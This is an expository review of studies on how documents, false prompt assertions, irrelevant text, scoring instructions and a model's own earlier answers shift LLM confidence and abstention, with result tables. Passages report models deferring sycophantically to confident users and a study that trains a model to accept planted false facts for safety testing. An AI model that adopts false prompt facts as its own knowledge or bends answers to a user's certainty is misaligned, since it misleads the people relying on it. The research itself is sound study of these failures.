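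Adding the label helped most on HotpotQA. Compared with confidence alone, it raised Gemma's selective accuracy by more than 10% at the strictest thresholds, and Gemini's by more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma on Musique. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and most of the errors that the formula could predict were already predictable from its confidence alone.

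Training the model to abstain worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". On Musique, the resulting models abstained on at most about 2% of questions, compared with 11.8% before fine-tuning, and answered about 75% wrongly. Fine-tuning on the same questions with no "I don't know" answers removed abstention altogether, so the examples of abstaining had some effect, but not enough to offset what the model learned from the definite answers.

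### Documents that contain a false answer

A misleading document can be more dangerous than an insufficient one, because it gives the model a specific wrong answer to repeat. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from the Natural Questions dataset, along with passages containing the correct answers. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to support plausible wrong answers. Three small models, Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct one and 15 with the misleading one.

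Correct passages led the models to answer many questions correctly on most attempts, while misleading passages led them to answer many questions wrongly on nearly all 15 attempts. The researchers then selected questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but usually got wrong with a misleading one. On these questions, all three models became more certain when given the misleading passage, whereas a cautious model would have become less certain because the passage contradicted what it had learned.

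"Certain" has an unusual meaning here. Zhou and colleagues did not ask the models how sure they were, and they did not use the probability of the answer. They computed an uncertainty score for each token from the K largest logits:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

In this formula, a_k is the logit of the k-th most likely token. Larger logits give a lower uncertainty score, even when the differences between them stay the same. With two options at 2 and 3, the score is 2/7, or 0.29. At 12 and 13 it is 2/27, or 0.07, although the softmax probabilities are the same in both cases. The score can therefore fall while log-probability confidence doesn't change. The comparison also averages only the lowest scores in each response, so it describes the parts of the answer where the model was most certain. Copying a name from a passage could easily produce tokens with low scores.

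The choice of questions limits the result too, because it excludes cases where the models kept to the right answer. The result shows only that this score gave no sign of conflict when models were misled. The prompt also asked for an answer "without additional explanation", which gave the models little opportunity to point out that the passage looked wrong.

One of the paper's examples asks Qwen who the president of the United States is. With no added text, Qwen answers "Joe Biden", which was out of date. When the prompt claims that an "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the model names him as president, with higher logits than before. When the prompt only tells it to think about who won that election, without adding any facts, it replies that it doesn't know, so text about the right subject doesn't always push a model to answer.

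Users sometimes want a model to follow a false document. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 chat models from 2024 and earlier, telling them to use only the supplied text. One question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the supplied text says that wood is magnetic. The benchmark counts magnetism as the correct answer because it tests whether a model can faithfully report a text's contents. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, graded answers against the facts. A confident answer that wood is magnetic is an error only if the user was asking about real wood rather than about the text, and the prompt may not make clear which the user meant.

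### False facts asserted without evidence

A user or developer may assert a falsehood without a passage to support it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in the system prompt inside a tag labelled "facts", such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They wanted to train a model to accept any such statement as its own knowledge, which would help with safety tests that require a model to hold a false belief. They started with an ordinary Qwen3-8B, and its behaviour before training shows the effect of the assertion alone.

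A statement counted as believed only if the model acted on it and did not name the prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning before it. On simple questions, the untrained model did this in 9% of responses. A separate test with 80 false statements also counted responses that named the source. The model went along with the statement in 30% of responses, usually attributing it to the prompt. It presented the statement as its own knowledge in only 8% of all responses.

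That attribution, as in "According to the facts provided, the capital is New York City," shows a reader where the claim came from. A grader who checked only for the city would count this as the same error as "The capital is New York City." The short answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment would have hidden this difference, which may partly explain why their models appeared more easily misled. Zhou and colleagues also used passages written to be plausible, whereas many of Sutradhar and Roger's statements were absurd.

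Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief inside the model using the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words they make more likely in the output. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared more often when the untrained model's prompt contained a false statement than when it did not. For this measurement, the model mostly processed answers that a trained version had written as if the statement were true. The results were similar when it processed only the prompt.

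After fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 false statements, the model accepted new ones as its own knowledge in 86% of responses to simple questions, and the signs of disbelief largely disappeared. The tendency to attribute a claim to the prompt therefore depends on a model's training. It persisted more in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After similar training, that model went along with about 90% of the false statements but presented them as its own knowledge in no more than 20% of responses.

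Assertions in a prompt can influence a model's behaviour despite the low rate of belief before training. In preliminary safety tests, small models often already acted as if the claims in an ordinary system prompt were true. Sutradhar and Roger point out that behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a claim about its own situation or is just going along with it.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

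Irrelevant text contains no evidence for any answer, so ideally it would leave a model's confidence unchanged. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested this with models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers presented a problem by itself, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem in the same chat, or together with another independent problem in a single message.

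The models, released in 2025 and 2026, are much more recent than those in the sufficient-context study. These are their results on 400 olympiad-level maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
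| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Every model reasoned less and got fewer problems right after the irrelevant text, but the loss of accuracy did not always match the loss of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini's reasoning was 74% shorter when an unrelated exchange came first, yet its accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point, so much of its usual checking there was apparently unnecessary. In closer tests with Gemma and gpt-oss, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems.

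The irrelevant text mainly shortened the reasoning that came after the model had found a possible answer, when it would normally double-check. In Qwen3-32B, working on an easier set of maths problems, it shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%. The models did not seem to mistake the Shakespeare text for part of the problem. When their reasoning mentioned the plays at all, it briefly dismissed them as irrelevant.

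The model might check less because its reasoning is shorter, so Rodionov and colleagues held the reasoning fixed. They took reasoning that Qwen had written with irrelevant text in the prompt, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones in different contexts. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The word "but", which often introduces a doubt, appeared in 46% of the continuations without the irrelevant text and 20% with it.

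In a test of stated confidence that used the same method, Qwen received partial reasoning that it had originally written without irrelevant text, and rated its confidence in the solution. It gave the highest possible score to 62.0% of these solutions when the prompt contained no irrelevant text, 68.0% with 128 tokens of it, and 90.4% with 16,000. For reasoning originally written after the 16,000-token text, the share rose from 41.2% to 85.4%.

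The solutions were identical in each comparison, so the increase is unwarranted, though its exact size is unknown because the share of top scores doesn't measure mean confidence. The problems also included no invitation to abstain. The experiment doesn't establish that including Shakespeare in the prompt would make a model answer a factual question it would otherwise decline, but higher confidence and fewer checks would both tend to make that more likely.

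Forcing the model to check its reasoning helped somewhat, and it helped more without the irrelevant text. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning that Gemma 4 had produced after that text. Accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the text stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when it was removed, close to the 72.7% Gemma 4 scored on the problems alone.

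Fine-tuning partly fixed the problem. Rodionov and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on examples that included irrelevant text. The model's reasoning was then almost as long with irrelevant text in the prompt as without it, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% after 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

A prompt demanding maximum effort was no more reliable. With it, gpt-oss wrote about 14% more reasoning both on the problem alone and after the irrelevant text, so its reasoning was still 51% shorter after the irrelevant text. Accuracy after the irrelevant text improved for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but fell from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss.

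## How do instructions and wording change the point at which a model commits?

An instruction such as "leave it blank if you're not sure" can change how confident a model must be before it answers, even though it doesn't supply a missing fact as a document can. Similarly, a student may leave a question blank in an exam that deducts marks for mistakes.

Some instructions also make factual claims. In the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. A model that believed this had a reason to lower its confidence in every option. The prompt also advised that "it's better to be safe than sorry", which only raises the threshold for answering. If a model abstains more after reading both, either the warning or the advice could be the cause.

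### The threshold that a scoring rule implies

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −L, and abstaining scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-L) = p(1+L) - L$$

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0, which gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With L = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3, it needs to be more than 75% likely. At a confidence of 0.6, answering gains 0.2 points on average when L = 1 and loses 0.6 when L = 3. When L = 0, wrong answers lose no points, so the threshold is 0 and the best policy is always to guess.

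The same reasoning covers other scoring rules. If a correct answer scores R instead of 1, the threshold is L/(R + L). *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used four such rules in its prompts, with thresholds of 0.89 (+1 for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one), 0.80 (+1 and −4), 0.20 (+4 and −1) and 0.11 (+8 and −1). The questions had four options, so a blind guess is right about 25% of the time, and under the last two rules even a blind guess scores better on average than refusing. If abstaining earns g points and a correct answer earns 1, the threshold becomes (L + g)/(1 + L).

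### Penalties that hardly change behaviour

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models apply this rule. They told ten models, most of them from 2025, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, and varied this penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty.

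Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct, since a penalty isn't evidence about the answer. The models went wrong in deciding whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 0.51 when the penalty was 10 or more. An answer at that confidence has an expected score of about −4.4 with a penalty of 10, yet only 19% of the model's decisions matched what the rule required given its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the rule to the stated confidences, all ten models scored better on this exam.

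This seems to conflict with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that higher thresholds in the prompt made models abstain more. But their prompt stated the threshold and told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and abstain if the rating was too low. Wang and colleagues gave their models only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. Perhaps models can apply a stated threshold but don't derive one from a penalty. The two studies also used different models and questions, so testing this explanation would require giving the same models the penalty in one prompt and the threshold in another.

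### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success by offering the model points for abstaining. Its prompt promises 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and asks the model to state its confidence. A system prompt also tells the model to be truthful, humble, careful about evidence, responsible for its words and clear. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model. When the model abstains, it must still give its best guess, so the researchers can check whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

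They built up the prompt in steps. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, on the 14,267 factual questions of the PopQA dataset, many of them about obscure subjects:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Share of those answers wrong | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 96.5% | 52.3% | – | – |
| +1 for right, −1 for wrong | 84.8% | 48.6% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
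| The same, and +0.4 for "I don't know" | 68.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 10.0% |
| The same, and the norms | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% |

The full prompt cut wrong answers from about 50 to 20 per 100 questions, and right answers from 46 to 36. Counting its best guesses, the model was right on about 45% of the questions both with and without the norms, so it had not become more knowledgeable.

Results on other datasets were weaker. On TriviaQA, the full prompt reduced the error rate of GPT-5 mini's answers from an already low 14.5% to 13.6%. On SimpleQA Verified, a much harder set, the model abstained much more, declining 26% of the questions, but its error rate on the rest was 87.1%, compared with 87.3% with no special prompt.

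Zong and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which makes it possible to check whether the models followed the threshold. With a penalty of 1, the formula gives (1 + g)/2. GPT-5 mini should therefore have answered fewer and fewer PopQA questions as the reward rose:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Answered, without norms | Answered, with norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 84.8% | – |
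| 0.2 | 0.60 | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Offering a reward made a large difference, but the size of the reward made very little. With the norms, the model even answered slightly more questions at the highest reward than at the lowest. GPT-5 mini's stated confidences covered much of the range, so a rising threshold should have removed many answers. A model could follow the rule and still show a flat pattern only if none of its confidences fell between 0.6 and 0.9.

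It also declined to answer 12% of the questions when mistakes carried no penalty and abstaining earned no reward, even though it should have guessed every time. The older GPT-4o mini declined 30%. The models seem to treat mentions of points as a general cue to be careful rather than calculate with the numbers.

### Permission to leave a blank

Giving a model permission to abstain can have a larger effect than any of these rewards. One prompt told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, without offering points or asking for confidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the PopQA questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a 2026 model, answered 70%. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, answered 0.2%, almost as if it had been ordered to abstain.

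Asking for a confidence rating had the opposite effect. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with that request and 25% without it, with the points and norms in place both times. The request was for a number between 0 and 1 and didn't include an instruction to answer more often. Zong and colleagues interpret the rating as a self-assessment that prevents excessive abstention. It may also give the model a way to express doubt while still answering.

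*Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a small one-person experiment that has not been peer reviewed, found a milder effect in nine open models. It asked them 247 obscure questions from random Wikipedia pages, using two system prompts. One specified only the answer format, and the other also told the model to leave the answer blank if uncertain. A judge model sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and doubtful.

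The second prompt turned 17.4% of the previously wrong answers and 9.5% of the previously correct ones into expressions of doubt, a difference of 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.8). The difference was largest in Llama 405B and Qwen 72B, which were also the most accurate initially. The gpt-oss models showed no clear difference.

Instructions can also lead a model to express doubt while still giving an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models from 2023 included a phrase of certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers by default, and in 65% when the prompt asked for one. Readers could infer little about such a model's confidence from a plain answer.

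### Phrases of certainty and doubt in the question

Users express certainty too, as in "I'm sure it's 1890" or "I think it's 1890". Kaitlyn Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, inserted 50 such phrases into questions for the language models of the time. Accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the phrase, and was 7% lower with phrases of high certainty than with phrases of low certainty. Phrases that cited a source, such as "Wikipedia says it's", improved accuracy.

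In a popular training dataset of web text, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in the answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty in the questions. The models may have been imitating this pattern. If so, "I think" helped because it made the text look more like the start of an answer.

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large 3. They added a user's opinion to each question, expressed with low, medium or high certainty, and then reversed the opinion. Their score compares how often a model gives an answer when the user favours it with how often it gives the same answer when the user opposes it, expressed as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A score of 0 means the opinion had no effect, and 1 means the answer was ten times as common when the user favoured it.

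The models generally agreed with the user more when the user sounded more certain, especially when the opinion was phrased as a command. When Llama had to choose the better of two responses, its agreement score for commands rose from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high certainty, which means agreement went from about twice as common to nearly 70 times as common. Opinions phrased as questions had almost no effect on Llama. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on contested debate questions, where it tended to move away from opinions the user expressed with high certainty.

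The largest scores need some caution because a few of them can dominate an average. Mistral reached 5.97 in one condition, close to the formula's maximum of 6, which means it almost never chose the answer when the user opposed it.

These questions have no right answer, and the models had to reply with a single token, so they couldn't abstain. The experiment shows that a user's certainty can change which answer a current model gives, but not whether the same phrase would make a model answer a factual question it would otherwise decline. Some change could also be reasonable on a factual question, because a user who is certain of a date may know it.

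### Telling a moved threshold from better discrimination

An instruction might make a model abstain more often on all questions, or mainly on those it would get wrong. One way to check for the second effect is to subtract the abstention rate on questions the model would get right from the rate on questions it would get wrong. Kumaran calculated this difference for prompts with and without a clause urging caution. The difference was above zero for every model and dataset under both prompts, so the abstentions were never purely random. In the *I-CALM* results for GPT-5 mini, the difference rose from 0.21 with the first scoring prompt to 0.44 with the full one.

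But the difference can rise even if only the threshold moves. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. It has low confidence in 20 of the wrong answers and 2 of the right ones, medium confidence in 40 and 18, and high confidence in 40 and 80. If it withholds only the low-confidence answers, the difference is 0.20 − 0.02, or 0.18. If an instruction makes it withhold the medium-confidence answers too, without changing its confidence in any answer, the difference rises to 0.60 − 0.20, or 0.40.

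A fairer comparison holds the number of answers fixed. Zong and colleagues took the answers each model gave without the points or norms and kept those with the highest stated confidence, as many as the model gave under the full prompt. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the answers kept this way were wrong, against 35.5% under the full prompt. The full prompt did slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (32.2% wrong against 33.0%) and much better for Llama 3 8B (51.5% against 57.1%). The paper's headline figure, a 28.7% improvement in the difference between the two abstention rates, is the average of a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini and rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

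For GPT-5 mini, the prompt mostly moved the threshold, and different wordings could have much the same effect. When the prompt included the norms, a reward of 0.4 for abstaining and no penalty for mistakes, the model answered 67.7% of the questions and got 41.4% of those wrong. Without the norms, but with a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.6, it answered 68.2% and got 41.8% wrong. Llama seems to have improved at choosing which questions to answer, since it gave more right answers at the same coverage even though fewer of its answers were right when its best guesses are included.

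An instruction could improve a model's choice of which answers to withhold in two ways: its confidence could get better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or it could apply its confidence threshold more consistently. Kumaran and colleagues model abstention as a gradual function of confidence, with one parameter for the threshold and another, the policy temperature, for how loosely the model applies it. With a threshold of 0.75, a model would withhold an answer with a confidence of 0.85 27% of the time at a policy temperature of 0.1, but less than 1% of the time at 0.02. Researchers can separate the two effects by measuring confidence in the same fixed answers under both prompts and comparing the AUROC for right and wrong answers, which doesn't depend on the threshold or how consistently the model applies it.

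## Does seeing its own earlier answer make a model surer of it?

In experiments, a model usually becomes more confident in an answer after seeing that it gave the same answer earlier, though its confidence should stay the same. Suppose a model replies that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and the user then asks for a final answer. The "1890" in the transcript came from the same network that now reads it, so it adds no evidence about the bridge. By contrast, a document can supply a missing fact, and an instruction can change how serious a mistake would be.

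### The two-turn experiment

Kumaran and colleagues measured this rise in their two-turn experiment, in which a model answers a question and then answers it again with its first answer either visible or blanked out. The figures below come from their July 2025 preprint. A version has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, according to the reference list of *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026).

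Each question offered two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers made the wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by 50%. With that gap, Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, was right about three-quarters of the time. Gemma answered with a letter, and the researchers computed its confidence in that letter from log-probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling.

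The second prompt repeats the question and Gemma's reply, then adds a user message containing advice from another language model. The message says this adviser was trained on the same dataset and gives its accuracy, which ranges from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agrees with Gemma's first choice, opposes it, or appears only as "xx", which makes the advice neutral. Gemma can then keep its answer or change it. The adviser is fictional, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy.

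In half of the versions, Gemma's first reply still reads "My answer is b". In the other half, it reads "My answer is xx", and the user's message mentions the replacement. Combining these two displays with three kinds of advice and six accuracies gives 36 versions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

A human subject would remember the first answer, so hiding it works only with a model. The researchers also read Gemma's confidence from its probabilities, so the transcript contained no record of that confidence. They could reuse each question in all 36 versions without one version affecting the next.

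When the first answer is hidden and the advice is neutral, the second prompt contains nothing new about the question. If the model changes its answer, the change comes from random sampling or the altered wording, so this condition is the baseline.

### What a visible answer changed

Across all the versions, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The averages conceal large differences between the kinds of advice:

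| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agreeing | close to 0% | 0% | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | 0.086 |

The 12% is derived from the other figures rather than reported directly. Most of the overall gap between 32.5% and 13.1% comes from the trials with opposing advice. But the neutral trials are the cleanest test, because they differ from the baseline only in the visible answer. Gemma never changed a visible answer in those trials.

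Excess confidence is Gemma's final confidence in the option it first chose, minus the confidence that Bayes' rule would give, averaged over the trials. A negative figure means underconfidence. Neutral advice provides no evidence about the answer, so under Bayes' rule Gemma's final confidence should equal its initial confidence. The 0.001 therefore means that asking the question twice made almost no difference by itself, while the 0.210 means that average confidence rose by 0.21 when the answer was visible.

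This score compares Gemma's confidence with its earlier confidence, not with the facts. But the option is the same before and after, so the entire 0.21 shift is unwarranted.

Seeing its earlier answer raised the model's confidence by 0.21 after neutral advice, 0.04 after agreeing advice and 0.39 after opposing advice (the visible column minus the hidden column). The increase after agreeing advice was small because confidence was already close to 1. Confidence had fallen a long way after opposing advice, so the visible answer could make a larger difference.

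Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from the psychology of human decisions. After people pick one of two attractive options, they tend to value it more and the rejected one less. In a related experiment, people made a two-way choice about the direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the choice they had just made.

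This effect differs from confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to information that supports an existing belief. Gemma gave agreeing advice roughly the right weight when its earlier answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too close to the maximum for the researchers to tell whether it gave such advice extra weight.

### How far advice should move confidence

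Gemma's handling of opposing advice was a separate error that worked in the other direction. Bayes' rule shows how large the correct change would be. Suppose Gemma's confidence in option b is 0.80, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks option a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is correct, the adviser picks it 70% of the time. The new confidence in b is

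$$P(b \mid \text{adviser picks } a) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

By Bayes' rule, Gemma's confidence should fall by about 0.17 from 0.80, and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, however, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, on average. A fall that large would take its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and Gemma would switch its answer to a.

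That last figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The 2.58 is an average over many questions and advisers, and the overshoot can't be the same for all of them. For example, if an adviser that is never wrong disagrees, confidence should drop to zero, so it can't overshoot.

Agreeing advice produced almost no overshoot. If the same adviser had picked b, the correct new confidence would be 0.56/0.62, or 0.90. Gemma's ratio for agreeing advice was 1.095, which would put its confidence at 0.91 in this example.

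From a confidence of 0.80, even a perfect Bayesian reasoner falls by more (0.17) than it rises (0.10). Comparing Gemma's falls and rises directly would therefore exaggerate how lopsided its reactions were. Dividing each change by the Bayesian reasoner's change avoids this.

The same error shows up in the decision to switch. With two options, Bayes' rule reduces to something simple: switch if the adviser's accuracy is higher than your own confidence. Using 10,000 questions per condition, Kumaran and colleagues looked for the starting confidence at which Gemma switched half the time after opposing advice, with its first answer hidden:

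| Adviser's accuracy | Where Bayes' rule puts the switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question. Gemma should have ignored the advice completely, but it usually changed its answer when its starting confidence was below 0.77. Above the switching points, the likelihood of a change dropped steeply, so a small difference in starting confidence could separate an answer that Gemma nearly always abandoned from one it nearly always kept.

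Opposing advice still lowered Gemma's confidence too much when its answer was visible. After subtracting the boost from visibility, the researchers put the ratio at 2.0. That boost was itself unjustified, and it partly offset the excessive drop. The results table therefore gives an excess of only 0.086 for opposing advice with a visible answer, which makes Gemma look better calibrated than it was.

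Training that rewards models for pleasing people might make them defer too readily to an adviser. Kumaran and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that sycophancy, as usually described, would also make a model give too much weight to advice that agrees with it, whereas Gemma gave such advice about the right weight. Their adviser was also a third party with a stated accuracy, rather than a user who keeps objecting.

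The 2.58 figure doesn't hold in every set-up. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided over three rounds of evidence whether to convict a defendant, and by default they came close to Bayesian updating. But the order of the evidence affected them, which it shouldn't. Their probability of convicting dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence.

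The adviser's identity matters too. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave four models conflicting advice from a person and from another language model. When the prompt described the person as an expert, models that changed their answer moved towards the person's advice in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the set of questions. When the prompt described the person as a friend, the range was 28% to 40%, so the models moved more often towards the other language model's advice. Gemma might have reacted quite differently to advice from a human expert with the same 70% accuracy.

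### Simpler explanations for the bias

The rise in confidence could have a more ordinary cause than the model's preference for its own choices. Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments, each testing one alternative explanation.

To test whether Gemma simply copies the visible answer, the researchers used a task it always gets right, picking the even one of two two-digit numbers, and prefilled the wrong number as its first answer. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%. If it were only copying, it would have kept both equally often, so it must have processed the question again.

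A visible answer may still influence Gemma, which kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on a task where it otherwise made no mistakes. The advice included in those trials may have caused some of these errors. The task is also easy to check, whereas Gemma has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer attributed to it when the question is about an obscure latitude.

The model may also favor its first answer because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge it must retrieve from its training. The prompt contains the first answer but not the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The researchers removed this difference by inventing cities with four-letter names and listing 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma was right 76.0% of the time, about as often as with real cities, and the bias persisted. Gemma changed its first answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 33.2%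 of the time when it was hidden.

That gap of 16 points compares with 19.4 points for real cities. The preprint's main text reports no significant difference in the size of the bias, but the caption to the matching chart describes the bias here as significantly smaller. The experiment rules out competition between prompt and memory as the whole explanation, but it may still be part of it.

In the remaining experiment, the user's message instead attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared, and Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

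This is the most informative of the three results. It is evidence against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to any answer one has read, because an anchor should work no matter who supplied it. It is also stronger evidence against copying than the wrong-answer test, because the letter was still there to copy and the only changes the preprint lists are in what the user says about it.

The result is odd from a Bayesian point of view. Another model of similar size is probably right more often than chance, so its answer would be weak evidence. Gemma's own earlier answer adds no evidence, because Gemma can answer the same question again using the same knowledge. Yet Gemma was influenced by its own answer and not by the other model's. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency, one of several theories of why a model relies on its own text.

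The attribution experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the first answer's author, because the new message also described that answer's accuracy as unknown and asked Gemma to keep track of two other models. The researchers also report the result as a rate of changed answers, which is a coarser measure than confidence.

### Other models and other questions

The researchers repeated the latitude experiment with larger models. GPT-4o got 93% of the original questions right, so for GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview they moved the wrong option much closer to the true latitude, which brought accuracy down to about 78%. OpenAI did not provide o1-preview's probabilities, so only its changes of answer are available. The two middle columns give the change in confidence between the first turn and the second when the advice was neutral:

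| Model | Reduction in changed answers when the first is visible | Confidence change, visible | Confidence change, hidden | Opposing advice, ratio to Bayes | Agreeing advice, ratio to Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | +0.210 | +0.001 | 2.58 | 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | +0.144 | −0.079 | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | +0.136 | −0.154 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
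| o1-preview | 24.5 points | – | – | – | – |

All four models kept their answers more often when they could see them. But GPT-4o's confidence fell by 0.154 when its answer was hidden and it had received no advice, possibly because replacing an answer with "xx" suggests that something was wrong with it. About half of the difference between GPT-4o's two conditions therefore comes from lower confidence when the answer was hidden, rather than higher confidence when it was visible. The same fall accounts for about half of GPT-4o's underconfidence of 0.312 after opposing advice. The results for Gemma 3 12B are easier to interpret because its baseline confidence barely changed.

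GPT-4o also combined the two errors differently. With neutral advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones, so it held on to its visible answers almost as firmly as Gemma did. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones. Seeing its own answer barely reduced GPT-4o's changes in that situation, but cut Gemma 3 12B's by more than half.

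A small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did not fit the pattern. It was close to chance on latitudes, so the researchers asked it which of two five-digit numbers was divisible by 8. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%). This backwards reaction reveals little about how the model weighs advice, and the researchers did not analyze it further.

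To test whether the bias was limited to questions about latitude, the researchers gave Gemma 3 12B hard factual questions from SimpleQA, with four options each. They fitted a formula that predicts final confidence from initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. The formula worked best when it included visibility and weighted opposing advice separately. It also closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school maths problems without refitting. The bias therefore extends across subjects, at least in one model with one style of prompt.

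All of these questions were multiple choice, and the models had to pick an option. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced the commercial ones several times. Other experiments are needed to establish whether the effect holds for open-ended answers and newer models.

### The same answer in the model's turn or the user's

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the closest independent test. They gave a model a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn, as its reply, or in the user's message, next to the question.

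They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used every option in turn as the proposed answer, so three out of four proposed answers were wrong, and many were options the model would never have picked. They measured confidence as the probability of "true" when the model judged the answer, as a percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number.

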